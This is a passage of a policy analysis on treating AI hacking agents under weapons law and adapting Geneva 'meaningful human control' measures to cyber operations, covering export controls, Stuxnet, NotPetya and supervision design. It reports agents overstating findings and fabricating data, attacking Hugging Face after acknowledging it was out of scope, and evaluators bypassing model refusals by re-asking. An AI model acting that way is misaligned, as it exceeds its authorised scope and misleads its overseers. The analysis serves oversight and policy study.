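Most of what is known about real operations comes from AI developers and security companies, which have only a partial view. GTG-1002 became public because its operators used a commercial service that Anthropic monitored, and Anthropic acknowledged that it can observe only the use of its own model. Armed forces that run an open-weight model on their own computers would leave no record with any developer, and they have good reason to keep a successful operation secret. The lack of confirmed military cases is therefore very weak evidence that armed forces are not using such agents.

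## Why general-purpose models fit weapon rules badly

Most of the agents in these incidents ran on models that companies also sell for writing code, answering questions and summarising documents. Nobody built these models as weapons, and most of their users will never attack anything. Weapon rules usually apply to objects that someone made or adapted to cause harm. A government that wants to apply them to a hacking agent must first decide what the weapon is and when it comes into existence.

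### The model, the tools and the instruction

A developer trains a language model on a large body of text and code, then trains it further to follow instructions. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, which cannot reach any network by itself. Someone then turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, a web browser and a program that scans networks. Nothing about the agent has to be hostile until someone gives it a task.

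If the model is already a weapon when training ends, governments have to control who may use it. The United States briefly did something close to this in 2026, using export law. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check nationality. Companies using them to find flaws in their own software lost them too. The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

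A rule on the tools would be narrower, since a model without tools cannot break into anything. But it would burden security companies, which test their clients' defences with the same standard scanners and exploit programs that attackers use. It would also do little against an attacker with a capable agent, which can write any tool it lacks.

The remaining possibility is that the instruction creates the weapon. "Disable this server" is a routine request when the owner sends it to test a backup, and an attack when an enemy sends it. The words are the same, but the sender's authority over the server differs. On this view, a government has nothing to ban, count or destroy, and can only regulate what people do. One section of President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes this approach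 by directing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to enter or damage computers illegally. However, nobody had instructed the agents that broke into Hugging Face to attack it, so a rule that covered only hostile instructions would miss that kind of incident.

### The same skill for attack and defence

People who repair software have to find its flaws first, and the surest way to prove that a flaw is serious is to write an exploit for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of the company's model GPT-6 Astra on 20 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, the model also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI is disclosing both to the software's maintainers. The model would have done the same work for an attacker, who would have kept the flaws secret.

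US policy depends on this overlap. The June executive order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. In the air-defence example, the hospital's software supplier could be using a model to find flaws in its software while the commander's agent uses the same model to exploit them. A ban on the model would stop the supplier from using it as well as the commander.

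An intruder needs to hide, while a company checking its own code does not, so skill at avoiding detection is a better sign of offensive use than skill at finding flaws. This sign is imperfect, because companies also hire testers to imitate intruders as realistically as possible.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Vignard asked what proliferation means when anyone can copy software countless times, almost instantly and at minimal cost. She expected lists of controlled software to be out of date before governments could agree on them. A list also cannot include a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

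Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access, so they can still refuse a request or cut off a user. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up those powers. How long any restriction on access can work therefore depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates this lag at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer exercises.

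Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again.

A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, appeared later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, found that it finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16, so this result fits a gap of about five months. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing difficult exploits. It could not run its own code through any of 41 browser flaws, while the leading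 models did so for 20 on average. This weakness would matter most against well-defended targets such as a military network. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tests.

A few months' delay before the same skill becomes available without safeguards gives defenders time to find and repair flaws, but it is a minor obstacle to an armed force, which can wait for a comparable open-weight model.

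Running a model still takes computing power, even though copying it costs almost nothing. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters will need a licence if they know a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, which they cannot do with weights. But at the prices AISI recorded, a single attack needs too little computing power for such a rule to prevent it. The rule is more likely to slow the training of new models.

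### Chemical weapons and the test of purpose

Treaties bind states, but companies own most of the strongest models. Vignard noted that some governments feared regulation would cut them off from civilian technology. Private ownership is the least unusual of these difficulties, since private companies also make most of the world's chemicals, and governments carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention by regulating those companies under national law.

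That convention handles dual use by defining weapons by their intended purpose. In the text published by the OPCW, the body that oversees the treaty, toxic chemicals are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine at a waterworks is lawful, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone sets it aside to gas people. The treaty lists particular chemicals only to decide what inspectors check. The definition covers a new poison as soon as someone invents it, which largely answers Vignard's worry about outdated lists.

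Intentions are hard to prove, so the definition adds a physical test. The "types and quantities" of a chemical must be consistent with the permitted purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify holding a small amount of nerve agent, but not a large stockpile.

This test works poorly for models. A general-purpose model can serve almost any purpose, and the same copy of the weights could be used to defend a hospital's network or to attack it. The material kept alongside the model is better evidence of its purpose. A team that only protects its own networks has little reason to hold stolen passwords for a foreign ministry or a detailed map of another country's air defences. A large store of unreported software flaws is also suspicious, and it is dangerous to keep. In 2017 hackers stole and leaked EternalBlue, an exploit that a government agency had developed, and criminals then used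 it in the WannaCry ransomware.

Governments would also have to decide what legal consequences a hostile purpose has. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits every use of poison as a method of warfare, so no military purpose that depends on toxicity is lawful. States have not prohibited hacking in war, so disabling an air-defence network may be legal, although disabling a hospital is not. A purpose test could therefore determine which AI agents count as weapons and so need human control, but it could not make them illegal in the way the convention makes nerve gas illegal.

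### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods and require export licences for them under their own laws. In 2013 the group added tools connected with "intrusion software", after proposals by France and the United Kingdom. Campaigners had worried about repressive governments, according to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018).

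The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a set of slides by government officials, defines intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and which also either takes or alters data or makes a program execute outside instructions. The Arrangement controlled the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. A British official explained that the software was left out because every instance is different and any infected computer could become an export violation. If so, the victim of a hack would risk breaking the law by taking an infected laptop abroad.

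The wording still covered too much. The slides list commercial software for testing a company's defences as a controlled item, alongside malware toolkits sold to the police. Just Security, a legal forum, thought it would be hard to write national rules that covered the spyware FinFisher but left out information about vulnerabilities and programs that update themselves. The control on "technology" was especially awkward, because a researcher who explains a flaw to a foreign company may be sharing controlled technology. When the United States proposed its own version in 2015, the security industry protested loudly. The government then promised not to implement the control and to seek its deletion, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute, but the other countries kept it.

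In December 2017 the group amended the text so that the controls on technology no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", as The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reported. Negotiators exempted these activities because they had been unable to write a description that separated harmless technical knowledge from harmful knowledge.

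Under the 2013 wording, a general-purpose model would probably fall outside the control because nobody "specially designed" it to avoid detection. Open-weight models would have a second ground for exemption, since the control leaves out software freely available to the public. ARTEX, the free framework in the FBI's alert, may be exempt for that reason too. A company that sold a finished hacking agent to foreign police forces would probably need a licence. The control therefore fits a commercial attack product much better than the model inside it. It would not affect an armed force that builds an agent for its own use, because nothing is exported.

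The negotiators also took four years to agree on the exemptions. At the current pace, open-weight models would match today's best closed ones in a fraction of that time, so a rule for models would need to protect security research from the start.

### What restrains these models now

Developers themselves impose much of the restraint on the strongest closed models. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal".

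This describes an autonomous cyber capability more directly than anything in the September 2026 characterization. But reaching the threshold only triggers safeguards, and OpenAI judges whether a model has reached it and can also rewrite it.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model is supposed to refuse such work for everyone else. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts against Astra still succeeded. The company also warned that its checks would sometimes block legitimate defensive work. Although OpenAI fully controls the model, it cannot reliably tell attackers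 from defenders by their requests, so it has to rely partly on users' identities.

The US government has no formal licensing system for models. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber skills advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order calls this voluntary and rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Just Security argued that a mandatory system would have needed existing statutory authority or a new law.

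In practice, the framework may not be fully voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in August that the export controls on Anthropic's models had made it "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also called it de facto licensing, and noted in October that the government had not published the framework or made clear which models it covers. Developers have a strong reason to participate after seeing the government shut down a competitor's product within hours.

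China may soon restrict open-weight models, which fall outside US companies' access limits. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed requiring licences to export the weights and core technology of leading models, and ordered exporters to register in the meantime. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would be covered if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or ranks in the global top ten on some measure. Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, but weights that are already public are exempt. If the draft becomes law, it could widen the gap AISI measured, since the strongest open-weight models in AISI's tests were Chinese. Companies could also release new models before the rules take effect or keep them just under two trillion parameters.

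These measures cover release, export and customers' access. None of them limits what an armed force does with a model it already has, so governments have not needed to write a military exemption into them. The executive order directs the Pentagon to defend its own systems and does not mention offensive use. The clearest military exemption is still the one for autonomous cyber capabilities in the Pentagon's weapons directive.

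### The assembled system

Drones and explosives are dual-use too, and this has not made weapon law unworkable. Quarries use explosives to break rock, and a drone that films weddings can also carry a grenade. Governments apply the law of war to the finished bomb and the armed drone, and leave the quarry and the photographer to ordinary regulation. The CCW's protocol on mines defines a booby trap as a device or material "designed, constructed or adapted" to kill or injure, so a soldier can turn an everyday object into a weapon by adapting it. By the same reasoning, the weapon is the agent that a military unit has equipped and sent into a network, and the language model is a component of it.

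Applying weapon rules to the assembled agent instead of the model is a good answer to much of the difficulty. A military agent needs a particular version of a model, a set of attack tools, information about the enemy's network, probably some stolen passwords, and orders. Somebody has to assemble and test all this and approve its use. Lawyers can review the result, and a commander can be responsible for it, without deciding whether a hospital's copy of the same model is a weapon. Such a rule would not cover criminals' agents, but weapon law was never the main means of dealing with criminals.

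The comparison with an armed drone is less exact in other ways.

| | Armed drone | Military hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it a weapon | A warhead and a way to release it | Attack tools, access to an enemy's network, and orders |
| Changing it back to peaceful use | The crew removes the warhead | The operator changes the instructions and the target |
| Peaceful use of the armed version | Very little | The unit can test its own networks with most of it |
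| Changes after launch | Few. It carries what the crew loaded | It may write new tools, find new flaws and take over more machines |

The Wassenaar Arrangement's drone controls show how much physical features help. They once covered any drone that could fly itself or go beyond the operator's sight, which did not clearly separate commercial drones from worrying ones. The group then added criteria for flight time and the ability to cope with a 25-knot wind. A model's parameter count and the amount of computation used to train it can also be measured, but they indicate its general capability much more than whether someone has prepared it for an attack.

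The most serious difference is that an agent can change after launch. A lawyer reviewing a drone examines the warhead that will explode, but one reviewing an agent examines only what it starts with. The agent may do its damage with something it makes or finds after the last human check. Astra, for example, used two unknown browser flaws that were not in the material OpenAI had given it.

An armed force could reduce this difference by limiting the agent to approved tools on approved machines. The agent in the air-defence example would then resemble a guided missile fairly closely. It would also be much less useful, because it might have to stop if the enemy changed a password.

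## Applying human control to cyber operations, element by element

Confining an agent to approved tools and machines is one way for a commander to keep control of it. Diplomats and campaigners in Geneva have proposed many others, all written with physical weapons in mind. Most have an equivalent in software, but the equivalents tend to fail where military and civilian users depend on the same systems.

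### What control consists of

The campaign organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a paper on British policy. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed it in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They expected almost everyone to reject a machine that applies force with no human control, and also an arrangement in which a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening. Starting from these two cases, they concluded that real control needs predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user with accurate information about the aim, the system and its surroundings. They also called for human judgement early enough to make a difference, and for someone to be accountable afterwards.

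With a hacking agent, accurate information is probably the hardest of these to provide. An officer supervising a drone can often compare its camera picture with a map or satellite image, but one supervising an agent inside a foreign network may know only what the agent reports. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the agent overstated its findings and sometimes made up data.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", because "control" could suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote a US delegation's argument that an operator who approves every strike by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment". Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in the system's performance.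 A government can strengthen indirect control through design and testing before anyone uses the weapon.

A joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC turned the idea into practical measures. According to Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the main difficulty is that the weapon's surroundings trigger it, so the user doesn't choose the specific target, time or place. They recommend a combination of three kinds of control:

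- limits on the weapon, including its targets, operating time, area and effects, and a way to switch it off
- limits on the environment, such as using the weapon only where no civilians are present
- supervision by a person who can intervene if necessary

Boulanin and colleagues did not tie these controls to any particular technology, so it is reasonable to apply them to software. Limits on the environment are the hardest to apply. A navy can choose an empty stretch of sea, but a cyber attacker does not own the enemy's network or know everything connected to it.

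The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander would call off an attack after learning that the target server also supports a hospital, the system should stop when it detects this. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for the outcome.

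A language-model agent could satisfy the tracking condition better than most missiles, because it can read a login page and recognise that it has reached a hospital. But it also has to act on what it recognises, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face went ahead after acknowledging that the company was out of scope. Tracing is difficult because a company trains the model, a military unit adds tools and a commander gives the order, and possibly none of them understands how the whole system will behave.

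### The measures in the Geneva drafts

The rolling text of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it in part III, paragraph 7. By the summer of 2026, most of them had moved to paragraph 36 of the draft report. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, that paragraph then required a responsible chain of command; limits on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements; human approval for any change to the target or mission parameters; and the ability to deactivate the system.

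Two of the December measures were in doubt by then. One restricted the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", which the ICRC read as a limit to objects that are military by nature. In August, the ICRC complained that the draft report had dropped this limit. The other measure limited the number of engagements. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked during the final week for it to be restored, because the chair's latest suggestions had left it out. The chair later told the preparatory meeting that the adopted report requires "control and human judgement" and specifies measures for exercising it. Türkiye's statement before adoption confirms that these include one on mission parameters.

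The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" was deliberate. Israel argued that the old order could suggest continuous human supervision, whereas people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Portugal insisted that control must be human. The United Kingdom replied that control by people is only one of several kinds that compliance with the law may require. The new order could matter a great deal for software, because a government could argue that an automatic filter provides the "control" and that a human need only exercise judgement when the operation begins. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to put "human" before both words.

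States also disagreed about how binding the measures are. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, although their details would vary with each weapon. It also noted that the measures set no maximum area or operating time, so a government that applied them to cyber operations would have to choose its own limits.

### Target types, area and perimeter

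A limit on target types can restrict a missile to attacking radars, for example, which it recognises by their emissions. The nearest equivalent for software is to specify which machines it may affect, such as those with a particular model of industrial controller or version of a program. But this usually identifies the type of computer rather than what people use it for. An object that emits like an air-defence radar probably is one, but a command post and a hospital can run identical servers.

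The ICRC's narrower rule would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature. The computers built into a radar would probably qualify, but an ordinary server that an army rents would not, because it is military only through its use. The rule would therefore exclude many more targets for software than for missiles, and would protect shared suppliers better than any of the other measures.

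The geographical scope of a physical weapon is an area on a map. For a cyber agent, operators can instead set a list of network addresses or named machines. The list can go out of date within days because providers reassign addresses, and many customers of a hosting company may share one address. Who owns a system and who depends on it matter more than where it is, so restricting the agent to computers in a particular city wouldn't help much. A server there may hold records for patients all over the country.

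A perimeter is stricter than an area if it keeps civilians out as well as the weapon in. The closest equivalent in cyber operations is a network with no connection to any civilian system. An attacker can look for such a network but can't easily create one, because asking civilian users to leave would warn the enemy. Isolation also cuts the link through which an operator could supervise or recall the software, so operators often have the least control after launch on the networks that are safest for civilians.

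Physical weapons also have limits that nobody needs to specify. A drone, for example, eventually runs out of fuel. Software has no such limit unless an engineer adds one. An instruction to stay within a list of addresses is a weak limit, because the agent may misread or disregard it. A separate filter that blocks all other traffic is much stronger, but it works only while the traffic passes through the attacker's own equipment. Once the agent is running commands on an enemy server, that server can bypass the filter by contacting other machines on its network directly.

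### Duration and number of engagements

Operators might allow a loitering munition to search for two hours. They can give a cyber agent an expiry time too, but its effects may last long after it stops. Software that runs for ten seconds can erase records that take months to rebuild. A useful time limit for a cyber operation therefore needs two figures, one for how long the agent may act and another for how long the disruption may last. The first is easy to set, but the attacker can't fully control the second because it depends partly on the victim's backups and technicians.

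In a United Nations transcript from 31 August, Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the wider the area it covers. This is a strong reason for short time limits on software operations, since the owner of a targeted server can add civilian services to it at any time.

Engagements are easy to count for a drone with four missiles. On a network, a single command from an administrator's console can shut down thousands of machines, so a limit on commands would restrain almost nothing. It would be better to count the systems affected or, better still, the organisations that depend on them. The limit must also apply to the whole operation. If each agent may disable ten machines and the operator starts 200 copies, the operation can disable 2,000 machines.

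The ICRC wanted the text to keep its reference to the number of engagements because it gives concrete guidance on the scale of an operation. This argument is even stronger for software than for physical weapons, because an attacker can copy software almost for free but has to buy each additional missile.

### Changing the mission and stopping it

Under the rule on mission parameters, a drone may not add a new kind of target or extend its search area by itself. The software equivalent is a list of targets, permitted effects and tools that the agent cannot edit. Engineers can store this list outside the agent and require a person's authorisation to change it.

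They cannot lock the agent's plan in the same way, because the agent's job is to make and revise plans. In the air-defence example, an agent might disable a supplier's service as a step towards its stated objective, without changing that objective. This counts as a change of mission only if the parameters list every system the agent may affect, not just the final target, and only that full list protects the hospital.

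The December draft from the GGE on LAWS mentioned changes made through "real-time machine learning". That wording would miss much of what changes a language-model agent's actions, because the model's weights normally stay fixed during an operation. The notes the agent writes, the documents it reads and the instructions it passes to other copies can still alter what it does next.

In a physical weapon, deactivation means an abort signal or a self-destruct mechanism. A language-model agent should in one respect be easier to stop, because a large model usually runs on computers that the attacker controls, and shutting them down ends its decision-making at once. But the small programs it has installed elsewhere may keep running, and the machines it has disabled stay disabled. Stopping the agent halfway through a repair or a careful shutdown could even make the damage worse. A sensible design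 would have the installed programs remove themselves after losing contact for a set time, although this would also remove evidence that an investigator might need.

The duty to operate under a responsible chain of command applies to cyber operations with little change. A particular officer can be answerable for an intrusion just as for a missile strike, provided someone has recorded which officer approved what.

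### The air-defence network and the hospital

The commander in the air-defence example could apply all these measures to the agent before it starts. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Measure | What the commander could order | How the hospital could still lose service |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Affect only servers that run the command software | The hospital uses software from the same supplier, and the agent confuses the two installations |
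| Duration | Stop after six hours and restore access | The hospital's technicians need two days to restart their system |
| Geographical scope | Stay within addresses assigned to the command network | One of those addresses leads to a server that the supplier shares among customers |
| Number of engagements | Disable no more than 12 machines | The shared server is one of the 12 |
| Mission parameters | Add no targets, and block access without deleting anything | The agent treats the supplier's login service as a route to an approved target |
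| Deactivation | Stop on command, or after ten minutes without contact | The login service has already failed |
| Perimeter and military objects | Enter no civilian system | Nobody knew that the command network relied on one |

Most of the failures in the right-hand column involve the shared supplier. Adding limits gives less protection than their number suggests, because several of them depend on the commander knowing what is connected to what. If the commander is wrong about that, those limits can all fail together.

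The most valuable addition would be an order that the agent stop and ask a person whenever it finds a connection to someone else's system. This would put the tracking condition into practice by making the agent respond to the fact that would change the commander's mind. The order works only if the agent recognises the connection, so staff would need to test the agent on networks with hidden civilian users. The commander could also insist on effects that are easy to undo. Even if the agent picks the wrong machine, blocking the operators' accounts for six hours is far safer than erasing the servers.

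### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two older pieces of malware, neither of which used a language model, show the importance of setting limits before release. In both cases, the attackers gave up most of their ability to intervene once the software began to spread.

Stuxnet contained unusually detailed limits on its targets, spread and duration. Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec analysed it in their *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). One version of its damaging code acted only if it found at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) from two particular manufacturers, running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Few industrial sites would have matched. Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB stick after infecting three computers, and it would not install itself after 24 June 2012.

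These rules correspond to limits on target type, spread and duration. They limited damage much better than they limited intrusion. By September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran but many in other countries. Their owners had to remove it, but there is no well-established case of it wrecking equipment at another site. Its makers could not rely on a stop command, because the computers they wanted to reach were not connected to the internet.

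Stuxnet's developers could write such precise limits because they knew the plant extremely well. That makes Stuxnet a less useful example for language-model agents, which help a commander most when the layout of the target network is still unknown. The more an agent has to discover for itself, the less precisely anyone can describe its target beforehand.

NotPetya, released in June 2017, had far weaker limits. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file taxes. It spread inside each network with stolen passwords and the leaked EternalBlue exploit. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The United States and the United Kingdom blamed the Russian military. Andy Greenberg reported in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that it hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv, and that the White House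 estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in its Odesa office, which was enough to bring down much of its worldwide network.

The attackers had the means to be more selective. Anton Cherepanov of the security company ESET found, in *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), that their backdoor in M.E.Doc collected the official identification number of each company that used the program. They could therefore tell which organisations they had reached, yet NotPetya did not limit its destruction to chosen targets. It is unclear whether they tried and failed to keep it inside Ukraine or did not care where it spread. An order to affect only Ukrainian companies would not have been enough, because Maersk's office in Odesa and its terminals abroad were on the same network.

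Every measure in the December draft would have required changes to NotPetya. It had no narrow target type, no effective perimeter, no cap on the number of machines it could affect and no remote command to stop it. A person decided to release it, and someone may well have approved the effect knowing full well that it was destructive, but approval alone did not limit the damage.

### How many supervisors an operation needs

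Supervision is the third kind of control in the SIPRI and ICRC study, and it becomes expensive when many agents work at once. The following example is illustrative and does not describe a real operation. Suppose 200 copies of an agent each take one consequential step a minute, such as entering another machine or changing a setting, and a person needs 30 seconds to review a step. The number of supervisors is

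copies × steps per minute × share of steps reviewed × minutes per review.

Having people approve every step would require 100 supervisors (200 × 1 × 1 × 0.5). If only one step in 500 causes an effect and people approve only those steps, the requirement falls to 0.2 supervisors (200 × 1 × 1/500 × 0.5), or a fifth of one person's time. Most commanders would readily choose the second approach.

The second figure depends heavily on the 30 seconds allowed for each approval. GTG-1002's operators spent two to ten minutes on each decision to exploit a system. At ten minutes for each effect, the operation needs four supervisors. Approving only effects saves labour because nobody examines how the agent arrived at them. If the supervisor also checks all 500 steps that led to each effect, each approval takes more than four hours and the operation again needs 100 supervisors.

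Averages also don't show when many requests arrive at once. A commander who wants an air-defence network to fail at two in the morning will want many effects to happen together. If all 200 copies need approval at that moment, a single supervisor will take 100 minutes to get through them and will be tempted to approve them as a batch.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), in its *General statement* (2024) to the weapons group, warned about oversight that is meaningful only in name. It argued that a human needs contextual understanding and the "cognitive and physical capacity to critically engage" with what a system proposes. By that standard, a supervisor with 30 seconds and a summary written by the agent would do little more than press a button.

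As a compromise, supervisors could review only the steps that take an agent into a new system, which would require fewer people than reviewing every step. If one step in 50 does this, spending 30 seconds on each review would require two supervisors, and spending two minutes would require eight. A military operation could realistically provide that many. People would also be reviewing the agent's actions at the points where it could first reach a hospital or a shared supplier.

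### What approval of the effect misses

A supervisor who approves only the final effect sees a proposal shaped by earlier choices. The agent may propose disabling the command network through a shared server because that was the server it managed to enter. A less harmful route may have existed, but the supervisor could ask for it only if they knew about it. The equivalent in a weapon strike would be choosing the warhead and the angle of attack before asking anyone to approve the target.

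An agent can also cause harm through steps it would not label as effects. Scanning can crash fragile equipment, and in July 2026 heavy agent activity made one of OpenAI's own services unavailable, apparently unintentionally. An approval rule can't catch an outage that the agent did not expect to cause.

Someone or something must also decide which steps count as effects. If software does this, people will never see the effects it misses. The 200 copies take 12,000 steps an hour, of which 24 cause effects. A sorting program that misses one effect in 20 would let more than one an hour through without approval. Engineers could reduce that number by having the program refer doubtful cases to a person, but people would then have more steps to review.

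An intrusion can also have consequences of its own. Criminals may be able to use backdoors that an agent leaves behind. A government that discovers an intruder in its air-defence network can't easily tell whether the intruder is gathering information or preparing a strike, and it may respond as if a strike is coming. Nobody at the effect stage can undo that alarm, because the decision that caused it came earlier.

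### Whether intrusion needs the same control

There are good reasons to control intrusion less strictly than effects. Entering a network and copying data is not an attack under the German and Costa Rican positions. It usually does no physical harm, and an operator can often withdraw. Intrusion also involves far more decisions than producing effects does. Requiring human approval for each one would make autonomous intrusion nearly impossible, and governments that already spy on one another's networks would be unlikely to accept such a rule.

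The argument for equal control is that access determines most of what can go wrong later, which is true of only some intrusions. An agent that reads configuration files on a military server has changed little, but one that obtains an administrator's password for a supplier with 200 customers has put all of them at risk, even if it never uses the password.

A graded rule would fit these differences better than treating all operations alike. For ordinary intrusion, a human would approve in advance whose networks the agent may enter, which systems it must avoid, and what it may leave behind. The agent could choose its own steps within those limits. For an operation meant to disrupt systems, a human would approve the particular systems, the kind of disruption, and its expected duration, with enough time and information to refuse.

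An agent should need specific approval for four kinds of intrusion. The first is entering a third party's network, because that party has no part in the conflict. The second is entering equipment that controls physical processes or medical care, where even a scan can do harm. The third is using software that copies itself from machine to machine, since NotPetya shows how fast such software can escape its creators' control. The fourth is planting destructive code for later use. Once the code is in place, the only decision left may be whether to give a single command, and the person who gives it may have had no say in where the code went.

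The control measures in Geneva do not contain this graded rule. Their limits on scale apply to engagements, so an agent could in principle stay within them all while it explored thousands of computers. However, the ICRC's explanation of the law offers some support for controlling intrusion. The ICRC told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, and not necessarily the weapon itself. If nobody can anticipate the effects without knowing how the agent got in, controlling the effects requires some control over the intrusion.

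### Defence at machine speed

The strongest practical objection concerns defence. Ireland had proposed that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore told the weapons group that this was inconsistent with the idea of autonomy and impossible when an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat. A program that spreads through a network in minutes could present the network's defenders with much the same problem.

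People can exercise control by making their decisions earlier. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had already asked delegations whether humans can exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target. Türkiye went further on 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, stating that control and human judgement do not require constant direct control in every phase, according to the United Nations transcript.

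Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, similar to the advance care directives in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. Responsible people would work out with experts what a system may do in future circumstances. For fast systems such as cyber countermeasures, staff would slow a simulation down until they could examine each decision. For many systems working in parallel, they would run large numbers of fast simulations and study how the results vary. If something went wrong, investigators could compare the system's behaviour with the directive.

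This answer is convincing for actions on the defender's own network. Staff can decide months ahead that software may disconnect an infected computer, cancel a stolen password or restore a file from backup. They know which machines they own and can test what happens when each one stops. They can also exempt life-support equipment, or require a person to approve its disconnection.

The case for advance authorisation is much less convincing for striking back at the source of an intrusion. The apparent source may be a hijacked computer in a clinic, and the defender cannot use a simulation to find out in advance who will own it. Advance authorisation is reasonable for a ship's gun because the gun fires at an incoming object in a small area of sky, and those conditions are missing here. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems will behave predictably enough to satisfy legal and ethical concerns,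 and an intelligent attacker makes prediction harder by looking for situations that the directive's drafters did not consider. A directive should therefore permit fast responses inside the defender's network and leave responses outside it to a person. It should also expire quickly, for the reason Ireland gave about ageing assessments.

Offensive operations are rarely as urgent. An agent may spend weeks getting into an air-defence network, and the commander chooses when the outage begins, so a person usually has time to examine the proposed effect and the route to it. The main exception is when defenders discover the agent and start to remove it. The commander can decide beforehand what the agent should do in that case too, and the safer standing order is to withdraw without causing the effect.

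## Banning a weapon or regulating conduct

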